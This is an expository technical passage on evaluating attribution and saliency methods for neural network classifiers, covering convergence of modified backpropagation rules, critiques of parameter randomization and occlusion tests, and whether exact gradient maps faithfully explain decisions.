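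Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 validation images. They devised a measure called cosine similarity convergence to see where the information disappears. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with a random vector, propagated it down by the usual rule, and did the same with a second random vector. The measure is the cosine between the two results at each lower layer, computed position by position in convolutional layers. A value near 1 means that the rule produces nearly the same pattern regardless of the relevance at the upper layer.

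Every modified rule tested reached a median of at least 0.99 at some layer, except DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, a version of αβ-LRP with unusually large weights. For the z+ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, so the effect does not require great depth.

Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the converging methods and ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. In the parameter randomization test, the converging methods' maps also changed less than the others', and they stayed similar even after some convolutional layers had been randomized. Because the sign of a z+ map sometimes flipped when the last layer changed, Sixt and colleagues also measured similarity with the inverted map and used the higher value.

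For a photograph containing both a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z+ maps for the two classes on VGG-16 looked the same. After scaling both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371.

Sixt and colleagues obtained different Guided Backpropagation maps from those in the 2018 tests by Adebayo and colleagues. They confirmed that a bug in the earlier code had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for early layers. The bug probably explains why the 2018 maps did not change at all, even though Nie and colleagues found that guided maps depend somewhat on the early layers. It does not explain the insensitivity to later layers, which reappeared in the new experiments.

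Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad also scored as converging, but the theorem does not cover them. What they block depends on the backward signal itself, so their backward pass is not multiplication by a fixed matrix. PatternAttribution, which multiplies each weight by an estimated signal direction, is also uncertain because its matrices can have negative entries and the argument for its convergence relies on measurements of a single set of patterns.

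### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, explains how the score differs from its value at a reference input, such as an all-black or blurred image. Like the z+ rule, it treats positive and negative contributions separately. Unlike that rule, it converts negative relevance from above into positive relevance below, and positive into negative, when it reaches a negative weight, so positive and negative relevance keep influencing each other.

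Sixt and colleagues removed only this exchange, so the positive stream passed through positive weights alone and the negative stream through negative ones. Each stream became a chain of matrices that the theorem covers, since the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The altered method converged as predicted, although rounding problems spoiled the measurement in the first layers of ResNet-50. Changing one part of a method gives stronger evidence than comparing separate methods, which differ in many ways at once.

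A small amount of negative relevance does not prevent convergence: αβ-LRP still converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier.

Several repairs restore some dependence on the class without stopping the convergence. One uses LRP-z for the fully connected layers and αβ-LRP for the convolutions. On VGG-16 its maps change under randomization, but Sixt and colleagues observe that regions brighten or dim while the fine detail inside them stays fixed. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, this combination does not solve the problem. Another repair, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. This makes a small difference visible, but the two maps have still converged.

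Sixt and colleagues also suggest why so few users noticed. There is no correct map to compare with, and most photographs in the standard datasets show one kind of object, so a map that doesn't depend on the class still highlights the right object. They accept that such a map may be adequate for some tasks, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, where the signs are local, low-level features and there is no competing object.

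### SplitLRP and SplitGrad

A method from 2026 runs into the same difficulty from another direction. *Hidden Monotonicity* splits a trained ReLU network into two streams, g and h, whose weights are all non-negative and whose difference equals the original network. The split relies on the identity

max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b

For the hidden unit max(0, x₁ − x₂), g is max(x₁, x₂) and h is x₂. At (2, 1) their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives (1, −1), the gradient of the unit. Cancellation happens only in this final subtraction, not within either stream.

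SplitLRP applies the basic LRP rule with a small ε to these streams, starting from the positive output for the class. The resulting maps hardly changed when VGG-16's last three layers were randomized, although their SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Hidden Monotonicity* attributes this insensitivity to exploding gradients. According to the paper, products of non-negative weights become so large that changes in the last layers hardly affect the relevance that reaches the pixels.

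Size cannot fully explain why the pattern in the maps stays the same, because the LRP rule rescales the relevance at every layer and keeps its total constant. Rank-1 convergence does predict an unchanged pattern. The two explanations are related, since without cancellation the matrix products both grow and align. On a network whose weights and activations are all non-negative, the basic LRP rule has no negative contributions to pass on, so it coincides with the z+ rule.

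SplitGrad uses gradients of the split streams, averaged over the channels of a layer, instead of relevance. To limit the growth of these gradients, it subtracts at each layer α times the product of the absolute weights above. The recommended values of α lie between 0, which subtracts nothing, and 0.5, which leaves a scaled copy of the original gradient.

In the same randomization test, SplitGrad's signed rank correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.71, depending on the layer and settings. *Hidden Monotonicity* describes SplitGrad and a related method, SplitCAM, as exceptionally dependent on the learned weights, but only the SSIM values support this. Gradient×Input had a signed rank correlation of 0.08, lower than any split method, and a HOG correlation of 0.31, compared with at least 0.68 for SplitGrad. The subtraction makes SplitGrad more sensitive to the weights than SplitLRP, but not more sensitive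 than Gradient×Input.

### A fixed image times random numbers

Gradient×Input loses no information from the top layers, but it can still look stable because randomization changes only one of its factors, the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect without using a network. They multiplied the same image by each of two random arrays that stood in for gradients. They concluded that the structure of the input dominates such products, especially for sparse images such as handwritten digits.

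Suppose a fifth of the pixels in an image of a digit are white, with the value 1, and the rest are black, with the value 0. Both products of input and gradient are then zero at every black pixel. If we rank the pixels by absolute value, the black pixels tie at the bottom of both rankings and the white ones fill the top fifth. The order of the white pixels in one ranking is unrelated to their order in the other, yet the rank correlation is 0.98. Any two unrelated gradients would give the same value, so we learn almost nothing about the network from the absolute rank correlation on such images.

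When the signs are kept, the rank correlation between the same two maps is zero. On average, half of the white pixels have negative values in each map, so they rank below the black background. A pixel that is positive in one map is equally likely to be positive or negative in the other.

The effect is weaker in photographs, which have few pixels that are exactly zero, but it works the same way. The magnitude of the product is the magnitude of the pixel value times that of the gradient, so for the same gradient, a pixel value of 1 gives a product ten times as large as a pixel value of 0.1. An absolute-value display shows these magnitudes as brightness, and because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels, the viewer sees the photograph. If all pixel values are positive, the sign of the product comes only from the gradient, and taking absolute values removes it. A diverging display keeps the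 signs, but the outline is still visible because bright regions appear as strong speckles in two colours and faint regions as pale ones.

Integrated Gradients can be checked exactly on a linear model with weights w. The gradient is the same everywhere on the line from the baseline x′ to the input x, so the map is (x − x′) ⊙ w. The derivation in Adebayo and colleagues' paper has an extra factor of ½, which is a mistake. If the weights are random, this map is a noisy version of the image, but its values still add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. A map can therefore resemble its input and still have score exactness. This map also has parameter dependence, since new weights change every value where the image differs from the baseline.

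### Leaving out the multiplication

If the input factor keeps the look of a map, a map without that factor should lose the look. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this on an Inception network in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They computed Integrated Gradients in its usual form and without the factor x − x′, which leaves only the averaged gradients. Then they randomized the network from the top down, with ten random draws at each step.

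From the third randomized layer on, the maps without the factor looked random, while those with it still showed the object. The SSIM without the factor was almost half of the SSIM with it. The rank correlation dropped to about zero for both forms as soon as the last layer was randomized. The multiplication therefore preserved the appearance of the map but not the order of its values. The main comparison used a single image, and an average over ten images gave a similar result.

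*Hidden Monotonicity* shows the same contrast within one method. When VGG-16's last three layers were randomized, Gradient×Input had an SSIM of 0.62 but a signed rank correlation of only 0.08.

Text provides a useful control because a sentence has no outline. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Both forms of Integrated Gradients changed immediately, with a median similarity near zero. BERT represents each word or word fragment by a long list of numbers, and the importance of a word is the sum of the attributions to that list. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in the sum, and the factor x − x′ adds no visible shape. The stability seen with pictures therefore depends on the pictures as well as the formula. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps computed with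 and without the factor.

### Edges in an exact gradient

Grad has no input factor and deletes nothing, but it can show edges too. For the one-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed, we can write out the gradient in full. The score is

S(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, zᵢⱼ), with zᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ wₖₗ · x(i − k, j − l)

where k and l run over −1, 0 and 1. Away from the border, pixel (i, j) takes part in nine units, those at (i + k, j + l), and enters each with the weight wₖₗ. The slope of a ReLU is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so the chain rule gives

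∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σₖₗ 1[z(i + k, j + l) > 0] · wₖₗ

In this formula, the gradient depends only on which of the nine units are on, and the pixel's own brightness does not appear. The gradient can therefore take at most 2⁹ = 512 different values, and it stays constant wherever the same units are on.

An edge appears in the gradient map only if it switches some units on or off, although Adebayo and colleagues take the formula to mean that edges will be visible. The filter in the earlier example subtracts the left neighbour from the right one, and for the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 it gave the gradient (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0). The fainter row 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 has the same gradient because the same units are on, so the map shows where the edge is but not how strong it is. The reversed row 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 switches no units on, so its gradient is zero throughout and the map misses the edge.

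These edges correctly describe the function that the network computes and are not caused by a modified rule. The final sum sends a signal of 1 back to every unit, so Guided Backpropagation has no negative signals to delete and returns the plain gradient. The network also has no biases, so the gradient times the input adds up to the score, which is 2 for the row from 0 to 1.

Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks. A random network with many filters will have some that respond to almost any edge, so its gradient could show outlines without training. But the signals that reach the lower layers of a deep network differ in size and sign from unit to unit, so the gradient also varies in uniform areas. In *Playing the Network Backward*, Grad's HOG correlation on VGG-16 is near zero, which suggests that little of the outline survives.

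## What passing or failing a randomization test shows

Judging an attribution method by a similarity score assumes that a map that changes more is better, that a map that stays the same does not depend on the network, and that neither the display nor the task determined the result. Critics have disputed all of these assumptions, although most of them accept that an explanation should depend on the parameters of the network it explains.

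### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that, under certain conditions, no map can score better by SSIM than random noise. Let A and B be patches from the same position in the maps before and after randomization. Their SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

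where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of pixel values. The theorem holds the means fixed and assumes that the expected covariance is not negative. The absolute value of SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The covariance appears only in the numerator of the second factor, so a covariance of zero makes that factor as small as possible. The first factor cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, because 2μ_Aμ_B is never larger than μ_A² + μ_B².

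Noise can make a method look far more sensitive to the network, even when the underlying maps are the same. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, with C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009, and both patches have mean 0.5, variance 0.01 and covariance 0.0075. The first factor is 1, and SSIM is 0.0159/0.0209, or about 0.76. Adding independent noise with variance 0.03 to each map leaves the covariance unchanged but raises both variances to 0.04, so SSIM falls to 0.0159/0.0809, or about 0.20. Pure noise with that variance would score about 0.01.

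Other measures have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues show that the expected rank correlation is also lowest, at zero, when the two rankings have no covariance. They also compute the mean squared difference between maps after dividing each map by its root mean square. This difference is 2 for unrelated maps with mean zero, and Grad and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in their experiments.

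Binder and colleagues infer that gradient maps score well on the test because they are noisy, and they describe this noise as largely decoupled from the prediction. That description is debatable for a ReLU network, because Grad consists of the exact weights that the network applies near the image. If the randomized network applies unrelated weights, the similarity should be near zero. The theorem still undermines any ranking by SSIM, because a low value could mean that the map changed with the network or only that it was very noisy.

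Randomization can also make a network harder to explain. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the squared error when a map is used to predict how the score responds to perturbed inputs. For Integrated Gradients without the input factor, infidelity was 0.0001 on the trained Inception network and about 17,900 after cascading randomization had reached the middle blocks. They suggest that the randomized function is less smooth, which makes the gradients noisier and the numerical approximation of the integral less accurate. A map may therefore change partly because its calculation has become unreliable. The figures may exaggerate this effect, since infidelity also grows when randomization makes the scores larger.

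### What randomization leaves in place

Anyone who concludes from an unchanged map that the method ignores the network is assuming that randomization changed the network's behaviour. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why the behaviour may have changed less than expected.

First, a cascade from the top randomizes the lower layers last. Partway through, the network is f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random layers above. If φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does f, whatever weights g has. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel zero both before and after randomization, and these shared zeros make the two maps more similar.

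Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12, randomized the layers above with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps for the correct class. Facial features, the outline of a fish, and a golf ball with its hole and flagstick stood out before and after randomization, while a lake surface, skin and grass had low relevance both times. They then left out the upper layers and computed maps for the sum of the activations at layer 12. Uniform surfaces already had low relevance in these maps, so at least part of the pattern comes from the trained lower layers.

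The logical argument is strict only for pixels that φ does not respond to at all. Most pixels in a photograph have some effect on the lower layers, and the argument does not determine how g should weight them or which sign they should receive. It therefore explains the dark areas that two maps have in common better than the bright ones.

Skip connections provide the second reason, because randomizing a layer leaves the signal that bypasses it untouched. If the layers above are approximately linear, the score splits into two parts:

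f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

θ stands for the random weights, and B(x) is the signal that bypasses them. If a method explains a sum by adding the explanations of its parts, its map must still include the map of B(x) when the weights are random.

Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34 at a time and plotted all 1,000 class scores for three images before and after. The old and new scores were clearly correlated. When they randomized a convolution in the last block, the LRP map for the correct class barely changed. LRP let them separate the part of the map that came through the skip connection, which stayed almost the same, from the part that came through the randomized convolution, which changed strongly but contributed less. Since the network's output had not changed completely, a completely different map would have misrepresented the network.

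This defence works for a single layer inside the network but not for the cascade, which starts with the layer that computes the class scores. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tracked the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet during the cascade. It fell to chance, about 0.1 per cent, as soon as they randomized the first layer in the sequence. If a map stays the same after that, the reason cannot be that the network still makes the same predictions.

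The third reason concerns large activations. Suppose a randomized unit receives some large inputs and some small ones, all non-negative, and every large input is at least K times every small one. The unit's new weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large inputs together add a positive amount, the probability that the small ones add at least as much is at most

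½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(number of small inputs / number of large inputs)

With equal numbers of small and large inputs and K = 10, the probability is about 3 per cent. With nine small inputs for every large one, it is about 9 per cent. Binder and colleagues estimated such probabilities from the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 images and found them small. They conclude that regions with strong activations will usually dominate the output, and therefore the map, even when the upper layers are random.

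The theorem covers a single unit. Extending it from activations to attribution maps also requires that an input that contributes more receives more attribution. Binder and colleagues prove this property for Gradient×Input, for a version of LRP and for Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. They do not prove it for Guided Backpropagation, which failed the original tests most clearly and whose backward signal does not contain the size of the activation. Zheng and colleagues also dispute the role of activation size, based on their experiment with backward passes from small activations.

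All three arguments are much weaker at the end of the cascade, when no trained layer remains. If a map still looks the same there, nothing the network learned can explain it. Large activations may still follow the bright or high-contrast parts of the photograph, but they then reflect the photograph and the architecture. The objections of Binder and colleagues therefore apply mainly to conclusions drawn from the first steps of the cascade.

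### Occlusion tests reverse the ranking

Binder and colleagues began their study because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. An occlusion test measures removal accuracy by covering or replacing the parts of an image that a map ranks highest, without changing the trained network. A parameter randomization test keeps the image the same and randomizes the network's parameters.

In their version of the test, Binder and colleagues replaced square patches, 8 or 15 pixels wide, with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image. They replaced the 30 patches with the highest average attribution, one after another. They ran the test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 with 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the probability after the softmax.

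Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat Grad, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, but Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three in the randomization test on the same networks. Binder and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that the randomization test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

The result shows that Guided Backpropagation finds patches that lower the score when degraded, but it doesn't show that the method traces how the network decides. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and degrading any part of that object is likely to lower the score. A map that marks the same object whichever class is being explained would therefore do well on such images.

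Blurring adds a more specific problem, because it rewards any map that ranks edges highly. A blurred patch of clear sky is almost the same as the original, so replacing it has little effect, while a patch full of edges changes much more. An edge detector might therefore score well too. The comparison by Binder and colleagues does not include an edge detector as a control, so it cannot show whether a map's score depends on the network or only on the photograph.

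Grad is also at a disadvantage because it describes the network's response to small changes, and replacing 30 patches is a large change. Averaging a map over a patch also discards the fine detail that distinguishes gradient maps from smoother ones. The reversal is therefore compatible with both sets of results, since Guided Backpropagation can have higher removal accuracy than Grad on typical photographs and still depend less on the network's parameters.

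### The network has never seen an occluded image

A network trained on ordinary photographs may react to an artificial patch itself, regardless of what the patch hides. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion creates partly implausible images and that different replacements give different results. They reply that randomization creates an implausible network, while occlusion at least examines the trained network that someone wants to use. They chose blurred patches because these keep the original colours and stand out less.

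In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the replacement matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They then removed patches in steps of 5 per cent, starting with the most important according to the map, and averaged the network's confidence over all steps. A lower average means that the map found patches that matter more to the network.

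The study replaced patches with a very dark or very bright value, both outside the range of the real scans, or with the lowest intensity in the scan. A fourth procedure, attention masking, blocks the chosen patches inside the transformer, which excludes them from the calculation without replacing them. The table compares a random order with Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Gradient Attention Rollout. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients position by position. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights across layers.

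| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Very bright | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With dark patches, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the unnatural values disrupt the network, so confidence collapses no matter where the patches are placed. They make this claim about fixed intensities in general, but their results support it mainly for dark patches, since Grad-CAM still had a clear lead with bright ones.

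The study is limited evidence about ReLU networks because it tested neither Grad nor Guided Backpropagation, its classifier was right in only 57 per cent of cases, and attention masking has no direct counterpart in a convolutional network. But it shows that the choice of replacement can erase or create a difference between methods. The reversal found by Binder and colleagues rests on one kind of replacement, at two patch sizes. Retraining the network on altered images avoids the unfamiliar input, but the test then applies to a different network.

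### Signs and scaling

Whether Integrated Gradients passes the cascading randomization test depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Adebayo and colleagues claimed that attribution methods lack sensitivity to parameters, which Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced partly to their ignoring the signs. According to Binder and colleagues, Integrated Gradients passes when the signs are kept, which agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' own signed rank correlations.

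The maps of Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input therefore pass the test when compared as arrays of signed numbers. Their failure comes from how the maps are displayed, and a different colour scale can partly fix it. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, and no colour scale can restore them.

Binder and colleagues point out another reason to compare signed values. In a ReLU network without positive biases, if the method distributes the whole score, the attributions for a positive score must have a positive sum at every layer. This also holds for random weights, so if a trained network and a randomized one both give positive scores, their maps will both have positive sums.

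The result of a randomization test can also depend on how the maps are scaled. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map by its extreme values, which a single pixel can determine. If the largest value in a map doubles while all others stay the same, dividing by the maximum halves the scaled values of all the other pixels. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the root mean square instead, which depends on all pixels and leaves zero unchanged, so zero still means no contribution.

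### The task and the network

MNIST images contain a white digit and nothing else, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network's map may also highlight it, because the digit is the only thing the filters can respond to. The two maps then agree even if the method is sensitive to the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that ImageNet has a similar problem, since its photographs often show one centred object.

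They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the network learns and also which images the tester uses, so the comparison mixes the effect of the network with that of the images. To separate them, they would compare maps across several tasks t for which the image x could occur:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

In this formula, S(x; Mₜ) is the map from a network trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map from a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test uses only the natural task.

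Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image from those a random network highlights. In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in a random 50% of MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map differed visibly from a random network's.

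In a second experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Grad and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In a third experiment, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy. Both methods highlighted only the relevant photograph for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning.

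These results show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. They fit the finding of Nie and colleagues that trained convolutional layers remove background from guided maps. If a network has learned to ignore baboons, those layers may filter them out, which would also remove them from the guided map.

But the experiments compare different networks, not two class scores of the same network, so they don't show whether a guided map can explain why a network preferred one class to another, which is where the method fails most clearly. The evidence also consists of example pictures without similarity scores. The revised criterion is easy to meet, since a visible difference on one artificial task will usually make the sum non-zero. Someone using an ordinary classifier still needs to know whether the map is informative for that classifier. Yona and Greenfeld themselves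 conclude that even when done carefully, the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

The network's architecture also affects the outcome. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the parameter test to three networks that locate and label objects in photographs. They scored changes in the maps by eye on 15 detections. All methods got the same score on EfficientDet-D0, and all got the same, lower score on SSD. They conclude that the outcome depends more on the network than on the method.

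Part of that conclusion follows from the design, because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs and Guided Backpropagation therefore behaves like the plain gradient. On a third detector, Faster R-CNN, the randomized maps showed a checkerboard pattern. The repeating grid kept SSIM high even though the centre of the pattern moved across the image, so SSIM overstated how stable the maps were.

The kind of data also matters. Integrated Gradients kept the outline on photographs, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues found no counterpart to it in their experiments on text.

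### Repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the known faults of the parameter test while keeping its basic idea. They first changed the order of randomization to start from the layer nearest the pixels. This destroys the trained features at once, so no intact lower layers can preserve the old map. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, SSIM mostly fell faster in this order. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z+ rule, which had hardly changed when randomization started from the top, now changed clearly.

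Both orders end with the same kind of fully random network, so their results can differ only at the intermediate steps. The faster change confirms that these methods depend on the early layers, but it does not show that they depend on the late layers, which turn features into class scores. The ranking of the methods also changed only slightly with the order.

Their first new test, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), addresses noise in the maps. It makes 50 noisy copies of the image, averages the maps over these copies for the trained network and for the randomized one, and compares the two averages. If noise caused the low similarity between the two networks' gradient maps, averaging should raise it.

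Smoothing strongly raised the SSIM of gradient methods and barely changed that of Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This kind of noise therefore explains roughly a tenth of the gap, and most of the difference between gradients and modified backpropagation remains. The test also evaluates a smoothed version of each method, which may behave differently from the version people use.

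Efficient MPRT, the second new test, drops similarity altogether. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are spread evenly. The score is the relative increase after all layers become random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

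If 90 per cent of a map's pixels fall into one bin and 10 per cent into another, its entropy is 0.33. If the randomized map fills four bins equally, its entropy is 1.39, and the score is about 3.3. The score is based on the expectation that a network without knowledge should produce a less orderly map.

This removes the advantage of noise, since a method that always returns noise has the same entropy before and after randomization. However, a histogram doesn't record positions, so if randomization moved every value to a different pixel, the score would be zero, as if the map had not changed. Grad could score low for this reason, which may be one reason why Guided Backpropagation ranked above Grad and SmoothGrad here. The new ranking is therefore weak evidence that guided maps depend more on the parameters.

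The results do not consistently favour any method. Random attributions ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP with ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked even lower. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests from 0 to 1 on how well they tolerated harmless disturbances and reacted to serious ones. One of the new tests came first in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes only by 0.651 to 0.650. The repairs therefore made the tests more reliable, but no test scored above 0.74, which is too low to settle a close ranking.

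The path distance in *Playing the Network Backward*, a later attempt, avoids SSIM by comparing the backward calculations instead of the finished maps.

### What the tests still license

Binder and colleagues would keep the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization changes a map at all. Every method Hedström and colleagues examined passes that test, including Guided Backpropagation. The test is too lenient to be of much use, because even a barely visible change would count as a pass. For example, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, counts SmoothGrad as passing, although randomization turns its map into something like a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise.

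Despite the objections, a map from a trained network cannot help its user find out what the network learned if it looks the same to that user as the map from a fully random copy. This narrower conclusion does not depend on SSIM, the order of the layers or a ranking of methods. It applies only to the network, kind of image and display tested, so the result of Adebayo and colleagues on a bone-age network is evidence against guided maps of that network, regardless of the results for pairs of espressos and baboons.

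Similarity after randomizing only the top layers is weaker evidence against a map, because even a faithful map may keep much of its pattern in that case. One can test whether a map depends on the class by comparing the maps for two classes in the trained network, as Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues did. This comparison needs no random weights, so the objections about implausible networks do not apply.

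Passing a randomization test removes one reason to reject a method, but it does not measure the method's quality. For Grad, passing adds little information because the algebra already shows that every entry of the map is a sum of products of the network's weights.

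## Is the exact linear map a faithful explanation?

The argument for the plain gradient is that a ReLU network computes exactly W(x)x + b(x) for a given image, and an exact account of a computation is faithful to it. On this argument, the linear map is a faithful explanation of the output, however noisy it looks.

The second step matches a common definition of faithfulness. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation the model actually performed, instead of approximating it with a separately optimized model. They apply this definition to B-cos networks, whose units respond strongly only when their weights align with the input. They note that ReLU networks can be rewritten exactly in a similar way, but that their weights do not generally have such a meaning.

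The first step is a theorem, so only the second is open to doubt. A network's computation includes the score for this image, the choice of active units, the response to other images and the preference for one class over the rest. An explanation can describe one of these exactly while leaving out another.

### Why these units are on

Applied to x, W(x) gives the exact score up to the bias remainder, but W(x) itself depends on x through the activation pattern. The map contains the weights that result from this pattern, but doesn't explain why the active units are on.

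A network with two pixels shows what can go missing:

S = max(0, x₁ − 10 · max(0, 1 − x₂))

At (3, 2) the inner unit is off and the score is 3. The gradient is (1, 0), Gradient×Input is (3, 0) and the bias remainder is zero, so the first pixel accounts for the entire score. But at (3, 0) the inner unit outputs 1, and the score drops to max(0, 3 − 10) = 0. The exact map at (3, 2) therefore assigns zero attribution to the second pixel, even though that pixel's value determines whether the first one contributes to the score.

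Differentiating a second time does not recover the missing part, because W(x) is constant inside a region. The full-gradient has the same gap because the bias of an inactive unit contributes nothing. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does credit the second pixel, because its path crosses the point where the inner unit switches off. It divides the score into about 1.70 and 1.30.

One can defend the map as a conditional explanation, since it correctly shows how the pixels add up to the score given which units are on. This is easy to check, but it leaves out how the input determines which units are on. A linear model has no such step, so its weights explain it completely.

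### The same probabilities with different gradients

Grad has parameter dependence, as the randomization tests confirmed. But a good explanation of a classifier's decisions should also stay the same when a change to the network leaves every decision the same, and Grad does not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this with a property of the softmax. If we add the same function g(x) to every class score, each exponential in the softmax gains the same factor, which cancels:

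exp(Sᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + g) = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The probabilities do not change, but every score's gradient changes by the gradient of g.

In the network with three hidden units, the scores at (2, 1) were A = 1 and B = 2.5, which gives B a probability of 0.82. Adding 10x₁ to both scores makes them 21 and 22.5, and the probability of B is still 0.82. The gradient of A changes from (−1, 3) to (9, 3), and the gradient of B changes from (0.5, 1.5) to (10.5, 1.5). The first pixel now dominates both maps, although the altered network classifies every image as before.

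*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the class scores always highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whichever class the network assigned, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of an individual score is meaningless on its own. That is too strong if one wants to explain the score itself, because the altered network has different scores and the map describes them correctly. But their objection does show that an explanation of the score need not explain the decision. It also applies to unaltered networks, because the classification loss minimised in training depends only on the probabilities and so does not penalise a component shared by all the scores.

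Score differences repair this particular fault, because g cancels in the subtraction. The gradient of B − A is (1.5, −1.5) both before and after the change. It correctly shows that a brighter first pixel or a darker second pixel favours B. However, one now has to choose a class for comparison, and an ImageNet network offers 999. The gradient of the log-probability combines all the comparisons:

∂ log p_c / ∂x = Σⱼ pⱼ · (∂S_c/∂x − ∂Sⱼ/∂x)

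For B at (2, 1), this is 0.18 · (1.5, −1.5), or about (0.27, −0.27). Here 0.18 is the probability of A, so the map's values shrink as the probability of B rises.

Using score differences does not solve the wider problem that two nearly identical functions can have very different gradients. For example, suppose the score for B gains a sawtooth that repeatedly rises by 0.001 over a distance of 0.001, then falls by the same amount over the same distance. The score changes by at most 0.001, but its slope changes by 1 almost everywhere. The difference B − A changes in the same way. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly note that the gradients of the loss, the error measure used in training, can diverge considerably when its values do not.

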